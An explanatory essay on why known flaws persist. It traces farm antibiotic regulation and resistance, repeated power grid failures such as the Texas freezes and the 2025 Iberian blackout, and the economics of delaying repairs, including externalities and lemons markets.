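Sales of the feed rose from about 70,000 tonnes in 1954 to about 450,000 in 1959, and by 1963 animals consumed about 44 per cent of Britain's antibiotics. American bacteriologists had found resistant bacteria in turkeys fed streptomycin as early as 1951. In Britain, the veterinary researcher Herbert Williams Smith reported the same link in pigs and chickens in 1956, after struggling to find farms without antibiotics for comparison. By 1960 he had shown that farm workers and their animals largely carried the same resistant strains.

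A government committee reviewed the use of antibiotics in animal feed that year. Braude asked Williams Smith for conclusive evidence that resistant bacteria from farms had harmed anyone, and Williams Smith conceded he had none. In 1962 the committee recommended extending the use of these feeds to calves. It accepted one restriction, that companies should not be licensed to sell a new antibiotic as a growth promoter if doctors or vets needed it for treatment.

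In 1965, Naomi Datta and E. S. Anderson showed that *Salmonella* could pass ampicillin resistance to other bacteria. Anderson ran a national laboratory that identified strains by which viruses could infect them. In the winter of 1961–62 it examined nine samples of a strain called type 29, and none were resistant. Three winters later it examined 800, and 784 were resistant. Most came from calves, and investigators traced most of the outbreaks to one dealer in Sussex. He sold week-old calves with six-week feeding kits containing antibiotics, and officials had no power to stop him.

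Anderson asked that any drug likely to be useful in human medicine be banned from animal rearing. He warned that nobody knew whether resistance would die out once farmers stopped using these drugs, so waiting might make the damage permanent. The committee first called for more research, then agreed in 1966 that another committee should look into the matter. The agriculture and health ministries then spent over a year arguing about whose drugs the new committee would examine. Then fifteen babies in Middlesbrough died of gastroenteritis caused by resistant bacteria, and thirty more died in two Manchester hospitals in 1968–69. It's not clear that either strain came from a farm, and Anderson thought the Middlesbrough bacteria could have come from humans or animals, but the deaths made further delay politically impossible.

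### The Swann report and its exemption

The new committee, under the molecular biologist Michael Swann, reported in November 1969. It concluded that farm antibiotics had already harmed human health, admitted it could not measure the extent of the harm, and refused to let a "cry for more research" delay action. It advised the government to ban penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters, and ministers did so in 1971. The European Economic Community adopted nearly identical rules.

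The committee left veterinary prescriptions alone. It saw almost no justification for giving antibiotics to healthy animals to prevent disease, but it proposed no enforceable limit because vets valued their freedom to prescribe. A farmer who had lost access to low-dose feed could ask a vet for the same drug at a higher dose, and the vet earned a 50 per cent mark-up on it. Farmers could also switch to growth promoters that doctors did not use. Kirchhelle attributes this outcome to the committee's membership, which included three vets and two agriculturalists out of seven, and to a British habit of settling policy privately with interest groups. He also points out that the policy relied on the 1962 committee's distinction between drugs, which made sense only if plasmids did not spread resistance.

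The ban only partly solved the problem, and farm use of antibiotics was higher ten years later. The committee had also declined to ban chloramphenicol, then a vital drug against typhoid, while admitting that this might be a mistake. By 1974 British laboratories were finding widespread plasmid-borne resistance to it in *E. coli*. The government set up a permanent committee to oversee antibiotics in 1973 but gave it no money or power, and it was gone within about a decade. Williams Smith and others who thought the rules too weak hesitated to criticize them because they feared losing their limited gains.

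Sweden acted next, banning all antibiotic growth promoters in 1986. In 1997 the European Union banned avoparcin, a growth promoter closely related to the hospital drug vancomycin. It banned four more growth promoters in 1998 and the rest from 2006. Vets could still prescribe antibiotics for whole herds of healthy animals, and EU law did not tightly restrict that practice until 2022.

### The American proposal of 1977

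The Swann report also worried the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Inside an Early Attempt to Restrict Antibiotic Use on Farms* (Schwartz, 2014) reports that after Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist who studied plasmids, gave a lecture at the agriculture department's research centre in 1970, somebody took him aside and told him he was meddling with the price of pork. He later joined an FDA panel, which concluded that low doses of penicillin and tetracycline in animals endangered people (Schwartz, 2014).

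In 1977 the FDA's new commissioner, the biologist Donald Kennedy, proposed to ban penicillin and tetracycline in animal feed and to put vets in charge of all other farm antibiotics. Farmers and drug makers objected that the science was unclear and the cost would be ruinous. They turned to Jamie Whitten, a Mississippi congressman who chaired the subcommittee that set the FDA's budget, and Whitten threatened to cut it. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary who oversaw the FDA, feared that Whitten would do so and that the cuts might spread to the rest of his department. Kennedy shelved the rules, hoping to return to them in a year or two, but by then he had gone back to Stanford University.

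The FDA left the proposal formally open for 34 years and withdrew it in 2011, after campaign groups had sued to make the agency act. In December 2013 it asked drug companies to remove growth promotion from the labels of antibiotics important to human medicine, and all 26 manufacturers agreed. The change was voluntary for the companies, but farmers had to follow the new labels because American law forbids putting a drug in feed for a purpose not on its label. Since 1 January 2017 farmers have not been allowed to use these drugs for growth, and have needed a vet's authorisation to give them in feed or water. In 2023 the FDA extended the authorisation requirement to injections and other forms. As in Britain after 1971, vets can still authorise the same drugs to prevent disease.

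### What happened to sales

The American figures below come from the FDA's annual sales reports and cover drugs that matter in human medicine. The European ones come from the European Medicines Agency.

| Measure | Farm antibiotics afterwards |
|---|---|
| British ban on two growth promoters, 1971 | Up from about 170 tonnes in 1967 to about 340 in 2016, pets included (Kirchhelle) |
| US proposal shelved, 1977 | No national sales figures until 2009 |
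| EU ban on the last growth promoters, 2006 | Down 53 per cent in 25 countries between 2011 and 2022 |
| US voluntary plan, December 2013 | Up from about 9,200 tonnes in 2013 to 9,700 in 2015 |
| US rules in force, January 2017 | About 5,600 tonnes in 2017, 6,100 in 2023 and 7,100 in 2024 |

The clearest success is in the United States, where farm antibiotic sales fell by 43 per cent between 2015 and 2017, though the rules were probably not the only cause. Large chicken producers were already giving up antibiotics because restaurant chains had asked them to. Sales have since regained more than a third of that drop, including a rise of about 16 per cent in 2024.

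The 2006 ban on growth promoters contributed less to the decline in antibiotic use on European farms than its timing suggests. In the Netherlands, vets prescribed more antibiotics for treatment as growth promoters disappeared, and total sales did not fall at first. Sales then fell by more than half between 2009 and 2013, after the government set a target for total use and farms had to compare their use with that of other farms. British sales, adjusted for animal weight, fell by 59 per cent between 2014 and 2022, also under targets. Limiting total use seems to matter more than prohibiting one reason for using the drugs, since farmers can usually find another.

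### Was there proof of harm?

Few opponents denied that antibiotics favoured resistant bacteria on farms. Like Braude in 1960, they asked for proof that those bacteria made people ill. In 1980 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that nobody had proved or disproved the danger. Schwartz wrote in 2014 that scientists still could not directly link the use of a particular antibiotic in animals to a particular person's illness.

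Investigators have occasionally linked resistant bacteria in people to drug use on farms. In 1965 Anderson found that many type 29 *Salmonella* samples from people and animals resisted furazolidone, a drug used only on animals. In 1984 American investigators traced resistant *Salmonella* in 18 people to beef from cattle fed a tetracycline for growth. Such cases are rare because a plasmid can pass through several species on its way to a patient, and doctors use many of the same drugs as farmers, so investigators can seldom tell where drug use first favoured a resistance gene.

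The opponents had a stronger case about the size of the risk. Kirchhelle describes farming's contribution to resistance as still contested, and pig farming has contributed practically nothing to resistant tuberculosis and gonorrhoea. Still, uncertainty about the number of deaths was a poor reason to keep feeding penicillin to healthy animals when the benefit was so small. A World Health Organization (WHO) panel that reviewed Denmark's ban estimated that the ban had raised the cost of producing a pig by about 1 per cent. Farmers who use the drugs keep that saving, while the harm falls on patients.

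### The position in late 2026

News reports in November 2026 were still repeating the most widely quoted forecast, which dates from 2024. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), published in *The Lancet*, estimated that resistance could directly cause 1.91 million deaths in 2050. About 6.3 million more people would die with a resistant infection that might have killed them even if the drugs had worked. Direct deaths would total 39.1 million between 2025 and 2050, with a range of 33 to 46 million according to EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026). The University of Oxford's *Antibiotic resistance has claimed at least one million lives each year* (2024) notes that resistance has killed at least a million people every year since 1990.

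These totals include people whom a better health service could have saved with existing drugs. *Meeting the 2024 UN General Assembly declaration targets on antimicrobial resistance* (Laxminarayan, Limmathurotsakul, de Abreu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the patients counted in the wider total never received the right antibiotic because they were misdiagnosed, the drug was out of stock or it cost too much. Others got fake or substandard medicine. These patients needed better access to antibiotics, so a simple campaign to reduce antibiotic use is hard to defend in poor countries.

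The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated in October 2026 that the country has more than 9.3 million resistant infections a year, which kill more than 39,000 people. IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections and 50,800 deaths annually* (2026) gives higher totals because it includes *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics often bring on but that is not usually resistant itself. The CDC's 2019 report estimated 2.8 million resistant infections, but the number did not triple between the reports, because the agency changed its data and methods, and it warns against comparing the two.

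England had more than 400 resistant infections a week in 2025, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026). Resistance is still getting worse even though people are taking fewer antibiotics, as Euronews' *Antibiotic-resistant infections hit 400 a week in England despite falling drug use* (2026) reported. This is roughly what Anderson feared in 1965. Resistance genes that have become common can persist on plasmids alongside others that are still useful to the bacteria, and travellers and patients bring in new ones.

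WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 of the 183 countries surveyed said they had a plan for tackling antimicrobial resistance, compared with 79 in 2017. Only 22 per cent said their plan was adequately funded and being carried out in full, and only 36 per cent had a national laboratory equipped to test for the bacteria and fungi on WHO's list. Governments filled in the survey themselves, so the true position may well be worse.

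Britain has had three five-year plans for antimicrobial resistance and spent over £560 million on it between 2020 and 2024. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) credited the government with progress on farms but very little on infections in people, and criticised the latest targets as less ambitious than the previous ones. The Department of Health and Social Care published its own progress report, *UK 5-year action plan for AMR* (2026), on 4 December. Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (2026) says ministers acknowledged in that report that the plan was not yet having the expected impact.

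### Why a new antibiotic earns little

Using fewer antibiotics can only partly solve the problem of resistance. In *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, Singer and colleagues (2026) compared people's consumption of each drug with resistance in over 30 million bacterial samples from 114 countries. They estimated that a 10 per cent reduction in use would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths a year worldwide, or half a per cent of all deaths from bacterial disease. Comparisons between whole countries are weak evidence of cause, but the study suggests that doctors will need new drugs as well.

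Companies have little reason to develop new antibiotics. Most medicines earn money in proportion to sales, but doctors should reserve an antibiotic that works where others fail for patients who have no alternative, to limit bacteria's exposure to it. This limits sales of the most effective new antibiotics. Achaogen, a Californian firm, won American approval for such an antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. A 2026 review of 25 drug companies found that the number of new antibiotics in development is shrinking, according to Citizen Digital's *Drug-resistant infections could kill over 8 million by 2050, report warns*.

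Under a subscription, the buyer pays the company for having the drug available, however much is used. Suppose hospitals buy 1,000 courses of a reserve antibiotic a year at £2,000 each. The company earns £2 million, or £1 million if doctors halve their use. With a subscription of £10 million a year, it earns £10 million in both cases. It therefore gains nothing by promoting the drug, and doctors can hold the drug back without reducing the company's income. England's health service began testing this in 2022, paying up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics. The government now plans to start contracts under a permanent scheme in 2027.

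The fee is hard to set because officials have to judge a drug's value before they know how badly they will need it. One country's fee also covers only a fraction of the cost of developing an antibiotic. If other countries keep paying per course of treatment, they benefit from the new drug while Britain pays more than its share.

The European Union adopted two measures on 25 November 2026 (German Center for Infection Research, *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*, 2026). The first is a common subscription scheme that member states may choose to join, in which some or all of a company's income no longer depends on how much it sells. Germany has not yet committed to joining. The second gives the developer of a priority antibiotic a voucher that extends another medicine's protection from competitors. This costs governments nothing at first, but health services then pay full price for the other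 medicine for longer, and the voucher does not make the antibiotic profitable to supply. In the United States, the Infectious Diseases Society of America was still asking Congress in October 2026 to pass the PASTEUR Act, a subscription bill first introduced in 2020.

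## Why do power grids fail in ways that earlier inquiries had described?

Frozen pipes are a simpler problem than antibiotic resistance, which is hard to fix permanently because bacteria adapt. Engineers have long known how to keep power plants running in the cold, and plants in Minnesota do it every winter. Texas still had to cut power to customers because of frozen plants in 1989, 2011 and 2021, and investigators blamed much the same equipment each time.

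### How one failure spreads

A power grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce what customers use from one second to the next. The frequency of the current depends on how fast the generators spin, and in North America it is 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second. When customers draw more power than the plants produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

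Suppose a grid supplies 60,000 megawatts and its rotating generators store enough energy to cover that for four seconds, or 240,000 megawatt-seconds. If a 1,000-megawatt plant fails, the frequency starts to fall at 60 × 1,000 / (2 × 240,000), or 0.125 hertz per second. Without any response, the frequency would fall from 60 to 59.4 hertz in about five seconds. Normally other plants raise their output quickly enough to stop the fall well before that.

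Low frequency can damage turbines, so plants disconnect if it lasts. Texas rules let them do so after nine minutes at 59.4 hertz, and much sooner at lower frequencies. Every plant that disconnects adds to the shortage. Once reserves run out, the grid operator's only option is to order utilities to cut off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. If the utilities rotate the outages, customers get rolling blackouts.

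Failures spread from line to line. When one line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to the others. A line that carries more current heats up and sags, and it may touch a tree and disconnect too, shifting even more power onto the remaining lines.

### How voluntary rules became mandatory

On 9 November 1965 a protective device in Ontario disconnected a line that was carrying a normal load. Engineers had set the device two years earlier and had not adjusted it as the load grew. The parallel lines overloaded within seconds, and about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States lost power. The federal regulator asked Congress for authority over reliability, but Congress did not grant it. In 1968 the utilities founded a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose rules were voluntary.

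In July 1977 lightning hit lines north of New York City, and the local utility's operators cut off customers too late to save the rest of the system. Some nine million people lost power, many for about a day, and looting was widespread. Congress responded with a law that let the government recommend only voluntary reliability standards.

Voluntary rules worked acceptably while most utilities were regional monopolies that could charge their customers for extra safety. Competition in the 1990s made it harder to pass on those costs. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, both involving lines that had sagged into trees, a federal task force recommended binding standards, and NERC itself asked for them. The proposal then stalled in Congress for years as part of larger energy bills.

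On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim, though none was carrying more than its rated load. A software fault had silenced the control-room alarms, so for over an hour the operators did not understand what was happening. The failure spread, and about 50 million people lost power. American and Canadian investigators found several problems that earlier inquiries had described, including untrimmed trees and operators who were poorly trained and could not see trouble in neighbouring areas. Their first recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties.

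Congress authorized binding reliability standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, usually with an industry vote, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but can't write the standard itself. The first binding standards took effect in June 2007, about forty years after the federal regulator first asked for the power to impose them. None of them required power plants to prepare for cold weather.

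### Texas in 1989, 2011 and 2021

| | December 1989 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand cut off on operators' orders | 1,710 MW | 4,900 MW | 20,000 MW at the worst point |
| How long the cuts lasted | Almost 6 hours | Over 7 hours | Over 70 hours |
| Response to the advice on plants | Voluntary measures, which lapsed | Voluntary guideline, and a state law on emergency plans | Binding state and federal rules |

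Many Texas power plants are built outdoors, which suits the summer heat but leaves small pipes exposed to the cold. A common weak point is the sensing line, a thin tube of water that carries pressure from a boiler to a gauge. The water in it hardly moves, so it freezes easily. The gauge then gives a false reading, and the control system shuts down a plant that is otherwise working. Owners can prevent this with insulation, windbreaks and electric cables that warm the pipe (heat tracing).

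The state's utility commission recommended better winter protection after the 1989 freeze but did not require it. Over the years, plant owners stopped carrying out the measures, according to FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011). Frozen instruments accounted for 69 per cent of the generating capacity lost in 1989 and 47 per cent in 2011. Of the 43 generating units that failed in 1989 and were still in service in 2011, 26 had problems again. At one unit, staff had unplugged the oil heaters in the summer of 2009 and had not plugged them back in.

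The 2011 report recommended that owners inspect their insulation and heat tracing every autumn, train their staff, and find out the lowest temperature at which each unit could run. It also suggested that new plants be designed for the coldest weather on record nearby, and that states consider compulsory winter plans with penalties. Breaking Energy reported that FERC commissioner John Norris stressed that the lesson would be learned this time.

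Texas passed a law in 2011 requiring plants to report their emergency procedures to the state, but it set no minimum level of protection. NERC started work on a binding winter standard and dropped it in April 2013. According to a letter from the drafting team (NERC, 2013), two NERC committees had advised against the standard because they thought the root cause of the 2011 failures was "not sharing institutional knowledge and business practices". They preferred a voluntary guideline.

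When the next severe freeze came in February 2021, 26 generating units on the main Texas grid still had no winter plan, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). Many companies had told the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs that grid, that they were ready for winter, but about 82 per cent of them had at least one unit that failed or lost output because of freezing. These declarations were a partial fix, because a company could make one without adequately protecting its equipment.

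In the 2021 freeze, 81 per cent of the freezing failures across Texas and neighbouring states happened at temperatures above the limit the unit was supposedly designed for. Some owners had ignored wind and freezing rain when they calculated those limits, although the 2011 report had explained how wind speeds up heat loss. Extraordinary weather doesn't fully explain the failures. The freeze lasted much longer than the one in 2011, but Houston had been colder in 1989.

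Early on 15 February, the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz and stayed there for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, another 17,000 megawatts of generation could have disconnected, possibly blacking out the whole grid. The operators prevented this by cutting off customers. They had to cut off so many that some utilities couldn't rotate the blackouts, because the circuits still running served hospitals, water plants and other essential users. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days. At least 210 people died, most in connection with the power cuts, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The state health department later raised the count to 246.

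Gas supply failed as well. A gas well produces a little water, which can freeze and block the flow. In 2011 this had little effect on power plants, and the report left most questions about gas and electricity for further study. But it noted that the rolling blackouts had stopped electric pumps and compressors, causing more than a quarter of the lost gas production in two large Texas basins, and it asked utilities to review which gas facilities should keep their power in an emergency. By 2021 most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed still had no such protection. Utilities cut power to some of them, which further reduced the fuel supply to power plants. Gas supply problems caused 27 per cent of the plant failures across the region, and freezing equipment caused 44 per cent.

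### Who would have paid

ERCOT pays plants for the electricity they sell, not for being available. This gives owners some reason to prepare for a freeze, when prices can rise sharply. In February 2011, prices reached the legal maximum of $3,000 per megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt plant could earn $300,000 an hour. But an owner would earn that much on only a few days in a decade and had to pay for insulation and inspections every year. Most of the harm from a blackout fell on people in cold houses rather than on plant owners. Politicians also had little to gain from prevention, because voters seldom reward it.

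Owners raised concerns about the cost when NERC proposed its binding standard. One response said that it might be "another 30 years before a winter event of this magnitude". Others wanted the market operators to find a way to pay for the work. Texas's grid is largely separate from the rest of the country's, which limits federal control over its electricity prices, but the 2005 act's reliability standards still apply there. FERC could have ordered NERC to write a winter standard after 2011 but did not.

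Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas valued the electricity that customers went without in the 2021 freeze at $4.3 billion. Preventing such a freeze would be worth up to $430 million a year if it comes once a decade, or about $143 million if it comes once in thirty years. These figures leave out the deaths and most of the wider damage, which other estimates put at $80 billion to $130 billion. According to the 2011 report, many of the repairs would not be unduly expensive, so the owners had a reasonable objection about who should pay, but a poor argument against doing the work. In 2021 FERC and NERC recommended giving owners a chance to recover the cost through the market or customers' bills.

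### The binding winter standards and the winters since

Texas made winter preparation compulsory from December 2021, about 31 years after the state's report on the 1989 freeze. The rules included inspections and fines of up to $1 million a day. A smaller emergency in 2018 led to the first federal standard, which took effect in April 2023. It required plant owners to have a winter plan that included freeze protection, but did not require specific measures.

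NERC's next standard, EOP-012, sets a temperature. Its first version required existing units to be able to run for at least one hour at their "extreme cold weather temperature", according to FERC's order. This is the temperature below which only 0.2 per cent of the hours in December, January and February since 2000 have fallen. An average winter has about four such hours (0.002 × 2,160), but a severe freeze can have many of them within a few days. The calculation also excludes 1989 because it uses data only from 2000 onwards.

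Owners can claim an exemption if they have a good reason not to install a particular protection. NERC's *Consideration of Directives* (2025) records that in June 2024 FERC told NERC to remove the wording about "reasonable cost" and "unreasonable cost" from the exemption's definition. The industry voted down two drafts of the standard's next version before NERC submitted it, Walton reports in *NERC proposes cold weather reliability standard*. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) approved this third version in September, and the standard took effect on 1 October 2025. It shortens the deadlines for repairs after a freezing failure and makes owners review their exemptions every three years instead of five, Utility Dive reported.

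Gas supply remains the largest gap in regulation, because FERC and NERC have no authority over gas wells. Texas now requires the gas facilities it considers critical to prepare for cold weather, but a power plant elsewhere can meet every federal standard and still run out of fuel.

In December 2022, before the first federal standard took effect, a storm disabled about 90,000 megawatts of generation across the eastern United States. Several southeastern utilities had to cut off customers, and the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered rolling blackouts for the first time. Texas avoided rolling blackouts in that storm and in the freezes of January 2024 and early 2025. It's hard to say how much of this improvement came from better-protected plants, because none of those freezes was as severe in Texas as the one in 2021, and the state had added a lot of solar power and batteries in the meantime.

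### Solar storms

Magnetic storms set off by eruptions on the Sun drive slowly varying currents through long power lines. Transformers are not built for these currents, which make them distort the grid's own current and disturb its voltage. Engineers had reported such trouble as early as 1940. During a storm on 13 March 1989, the distortion made seven voltage-control devices in Quebec disconnect within about a minute. The grid collapsed, and six million people lost power for around nine hours.

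After a geomagnetic storm blacked out Quebec in 1989, the province's utility, Hydro-Québec, adjusted its equipment and added devices that block the currents such storms induce in power lines. In the United States, FERC ordered NERC to write standards in 2013. The standard requiring utilities to assess their grids against a severe storm followed in 2016, 27 years after the blackout.

NERC based that assessment on a storm expected once a century. The electric field in the ground, in volts per kilometre, is 8 × α × β, where α depends on magnetic latitude and β on the local rock. Both are 1 in Quebec. At a magnetic latitude of 50 degrees, α is about 0.3, so a utility there on rock like Quebec's would plan for about 2.4 volts per kilometre.

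Critics led by John Kappenman, an engineer who models geomagnetic storms, called the benchmark too low because NERC had averaged measurements over wide areas, which hides local peaks. FERC partly agreed, and NERC added a second test with a local peak of 12 volts per kilometre. Kappenman also warned that an extreme storm could destroy hundreds of transformers and leave some areas without power for months or longer, while NERC thought a temporary collapse was more likely. The storm of May 2024, the strongest in about twenty years, caused few problems, but it was weaker than the 1989 storm, so it doesn't show how much damage an extreme storm would do.

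### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in about 90 seconds, and restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain (Digital Substation, 2026). In its final inquiry, ENTSO-E (2026), the European association of grid operators, attributed the blackout to a combination of causes, including power oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected in quick succession.

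Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure on a line. It tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded, and power plants can lower it by absorbing reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Spain relied mainly on conventional plants to do this. Most wind and solar farms followed a fixed setting regardless of the voltage. When the voltage rose too far, generators disconnected to avoid damage. Some had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further and more disconnected.

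UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* notes the inquiry's finding that even much more inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, would not have prevented the collapse. Many commentators blamed too little inertia or the amount of renewable energy. Wind and solar farms can help to control voltage if the rules require it and owners fit suitable controls.

Spain's gap in voltage control was known before the 2025 Iberian blackout. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had proposed years earlier that wind and solar farms should help to control voltage. In February 2025 its parent company warned investors that renewable plants without the right technical capabilities could disconnect during a disturbance, possibly on a large scale. Spain's regulator approved the new voltage rules in June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia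 blackout* (2026) reported the finding that a rare coincidence of factors caused the blackout. That is a fair description of the day, since a chain of disconnections caused by rising voltage had not blacked out a country in continental Europe before.

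## When does it pay to leave a known flaw in place?

After the 2011 freeze, the owners of Texas power plants knew that their pipes could freeze again, but many did not protect them adequately. A careful, well-informed owner can make that choice if waiting saves the owner more than they expect to lose, even when the repair's benefits to everyone combined would be well worth its cost.

### A rule for postponing a repair by one year

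Suppose a company is deciding whether to repair a known flaw now or in a year. The repair costs C today, and its cost grows at a yearly rate g, which is negative if repairs are getting cheaper. Money earns interest at a yearly rate r. The flaw has a probability p of causing a failure during the year. A failure would cost L in total, at the year's end, and the company would bear a share s of that loss.

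If the company waits, its C grows to (1 + r)C. The repair then costs (1 + g)C, so waiting saves the difference, (r − g)C. The company's expected loss from waiting is s·p·L. Postponing therefore pays when

(r − g)C > s·p·L

Suppose a repair costs $10 million and gets 5 per cent cheaper each year, with interest at 8 per cent. The flaw has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, of which the company would bear a tenth. Waiting a year saves the company (0.08 + 0.05) × $10 million, or $1.3 million. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $1 million, so it waits, even though the expected loss to society as a whole is $10 million.

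A year later, if nothing has gone wrong, the company faces almost the same calculation. The repair now costs $9.5 million, waiting another year saves $1.235 million, and the expected loss is still $1 million. Waiting is cheaper six years in a row, until the repair cost falls to about $7.4 million and the saving drops below $1 million. Over those six years, the chance of the billion-dollar failure adds up to about 6 per cent.

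The company may never make the repair if it would bear a smaller share of the loss. If its share is only 5 per cent and the repair still costs $10 million, each year of waiting saves it $800,000 and costs it $500,000. A company can leave a flaw in place for forty years this way by repeatedly deciding to wait one more year.

The table starts from the first example and changes one number at a time.

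| Change | Saved by waiting a year | Company's expected loss | Company's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.3 million | $1 million | Wait |
| A deadline makes failure certain (p = 100%) | $1.3 million | $100 million | Repair |
| Liability doubles the company's share (s = 20%) | $1.3 million | $2 million | Repair |
| Growing dependence makes the repair dearer (g = +5%) | $0.3 million | $1 million | Repair |

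The deadline explains much of the timing of the Y2K repairs. But a large bank needed several years for the work, so it had to start well before the date given by the rule for a one-year delay.

Growing dependence on a flawed design is a good reason to repair it early, because each year's delay makes the repair more expensive while other people are still building on it. But once the cost has grown, it stays high. Suppose the repair now costs $100 million and the cost has stopped rising. Waiting saves $8 million a year, and the company would have to bear more than 80 per cent of the loss before the repair paid. Lock-in therefore leaves a company that didn't act early with a more expensive repair and a reason to keep postponing it.

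Delay can also be right for society. If s is 1, so that the decider bears the whole loss, waiting is the better choice in the first example when the yearly chance of failure is below 0.13 per cent. Waiting can also be right when repairs are rapidly getting cheaper, as Y2K repairs did, provided that failure in the meantime would be only a nuisance. It can also show whether a repair is needed. Companies that waited for the tests of late 1999 before replacing equipment that contained embedded chips could see that most of it was sound. The rule leaves out the value of such information, so it understates the case for waiting when good tests are coming. It also leaves out harm that outlasts the delay, such as the spread of resistance genes during a year of careless antibiotic use, which remain after the use stops.

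The rule depends on p and L, which nobody knows. One Texas owner thought it might be thirty years before another freeze like that of 2011, but the next one came after ten. A threefold error in p can easily change the answer, and an owner who would rather not pay has every reason to prefer the lower figure. Few managers make the calculation explicitly, and one who has to meet this year's budget may behave as if the interest rate were 30 per cent. The rule can help show whether incentives favour repair or delay, but it can't predict the year of a repair.

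### Who bears the loss

In the first example, people outside the company expect to lose $9 million from each year's delay. This is the externality, and it exists because the company has no financial reason to count their losses. Its size depends partly on the law. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), gave the example of cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

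This comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks also differed in other ways. But the technology was much the same everywhere, so the difference in liability is a plausible explanation. *Economics of Information Security* (2005) describes a similar split in hospitals, where administrators specified medical-records systems that managed bills thoroughly but protected patients' privacy less well.

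Externalities also arise when thousands of people each contribute a little to the harm. Around 2000, attackers took over large numbers of private computers and used them to flood websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that a computer owner might gladly spend $100 on protection against viruses, but would hardly spend $1 to stop the machine from being used to attack Amazon. He proposed making network operators liable for damage from traffic that came from their networks, since they could pressure their users or install the protection themselves.

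Making those who leave a flaw in place pay for the harm does not always work. A firm worth $50 million can pay at most 5 per cent of a $1 billion loss, whatever a court decides. Victims also have to show who harmed them. That was hard with asbestos, which took decades to cause disease, and it is nearly impossible with a resistance gene that has passed through several species of bacteria. Fear of lawsuits can even delay repairs, as it did when lawyers discouraged companies from sharing their Y2K test results.

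### Buyers who cannot see safety

If customers preferred safer products and could recognise them, a company that repaired its flaws would win business from those that didn't. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what happens when customers can't recognise quality. In Anderson's simple version of the argument, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which but buyers don't, so a buyer will pay at most the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars refuse to sell. Buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000.

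Akerlof's own model has a more extreme result. Suppose cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars they value below $1,000. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. At $750, the average car on offer is worth only about $560 to buyers. At any price, buyers value the average car on offer at no more than three-quarters of the price, so no cars are sold, even though every sale would have benefited both sides.

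Safety is often hard to see in the same way. A software firm that checks its code thoroughly has higher costs than its rivals, but customers can't tell which code was checked until something fails. They can see the price, features and speed, which is partly why Tony Hoare's customers declined the checks his team offered. Akerlof noted that good quality in such a market raises the average that buyers expect, so the reward goes mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who paid for it.

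Anderson added that software markets reward speed. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch once they have built their work around it. The first firm to attract enough users may therefore take most of the market. He summed up the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and called it perfectly rational in many such markets. Competing AI laboratories may feel similar pressure. A software firm trying to win a market also has to attract outside developers, whose programs make its product useful, and strict security makes the developers' work harder.

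Inspection can help, but it matters who pays the inspector. Under the Orange Book, an American standard for secure computers, the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on. A later European scheme made the seller pay, and the international Common Criteria copied this. Anderson pointed out that this gave sellers an incentive to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such certificates and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. This doesn't show how often the scheme failed, because disputed certificates are likely to be worse than average.

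Akerlof listed several ways markets overcome the problem. Sellers offer guarantees, build up brands that customers can abandon after a bad experience, and hire people with licences or degrees. Sellers of good products also have a strong reason to prove their quality if doing so is easy, and buyers then become suspicious of sellers who offer no proof. Evidence from actual car markets is mixed. In 1982 the economist Eric Bond found that pickup trucks bought second-hand had needed no more maintenance than similar trucks still with their first owners.

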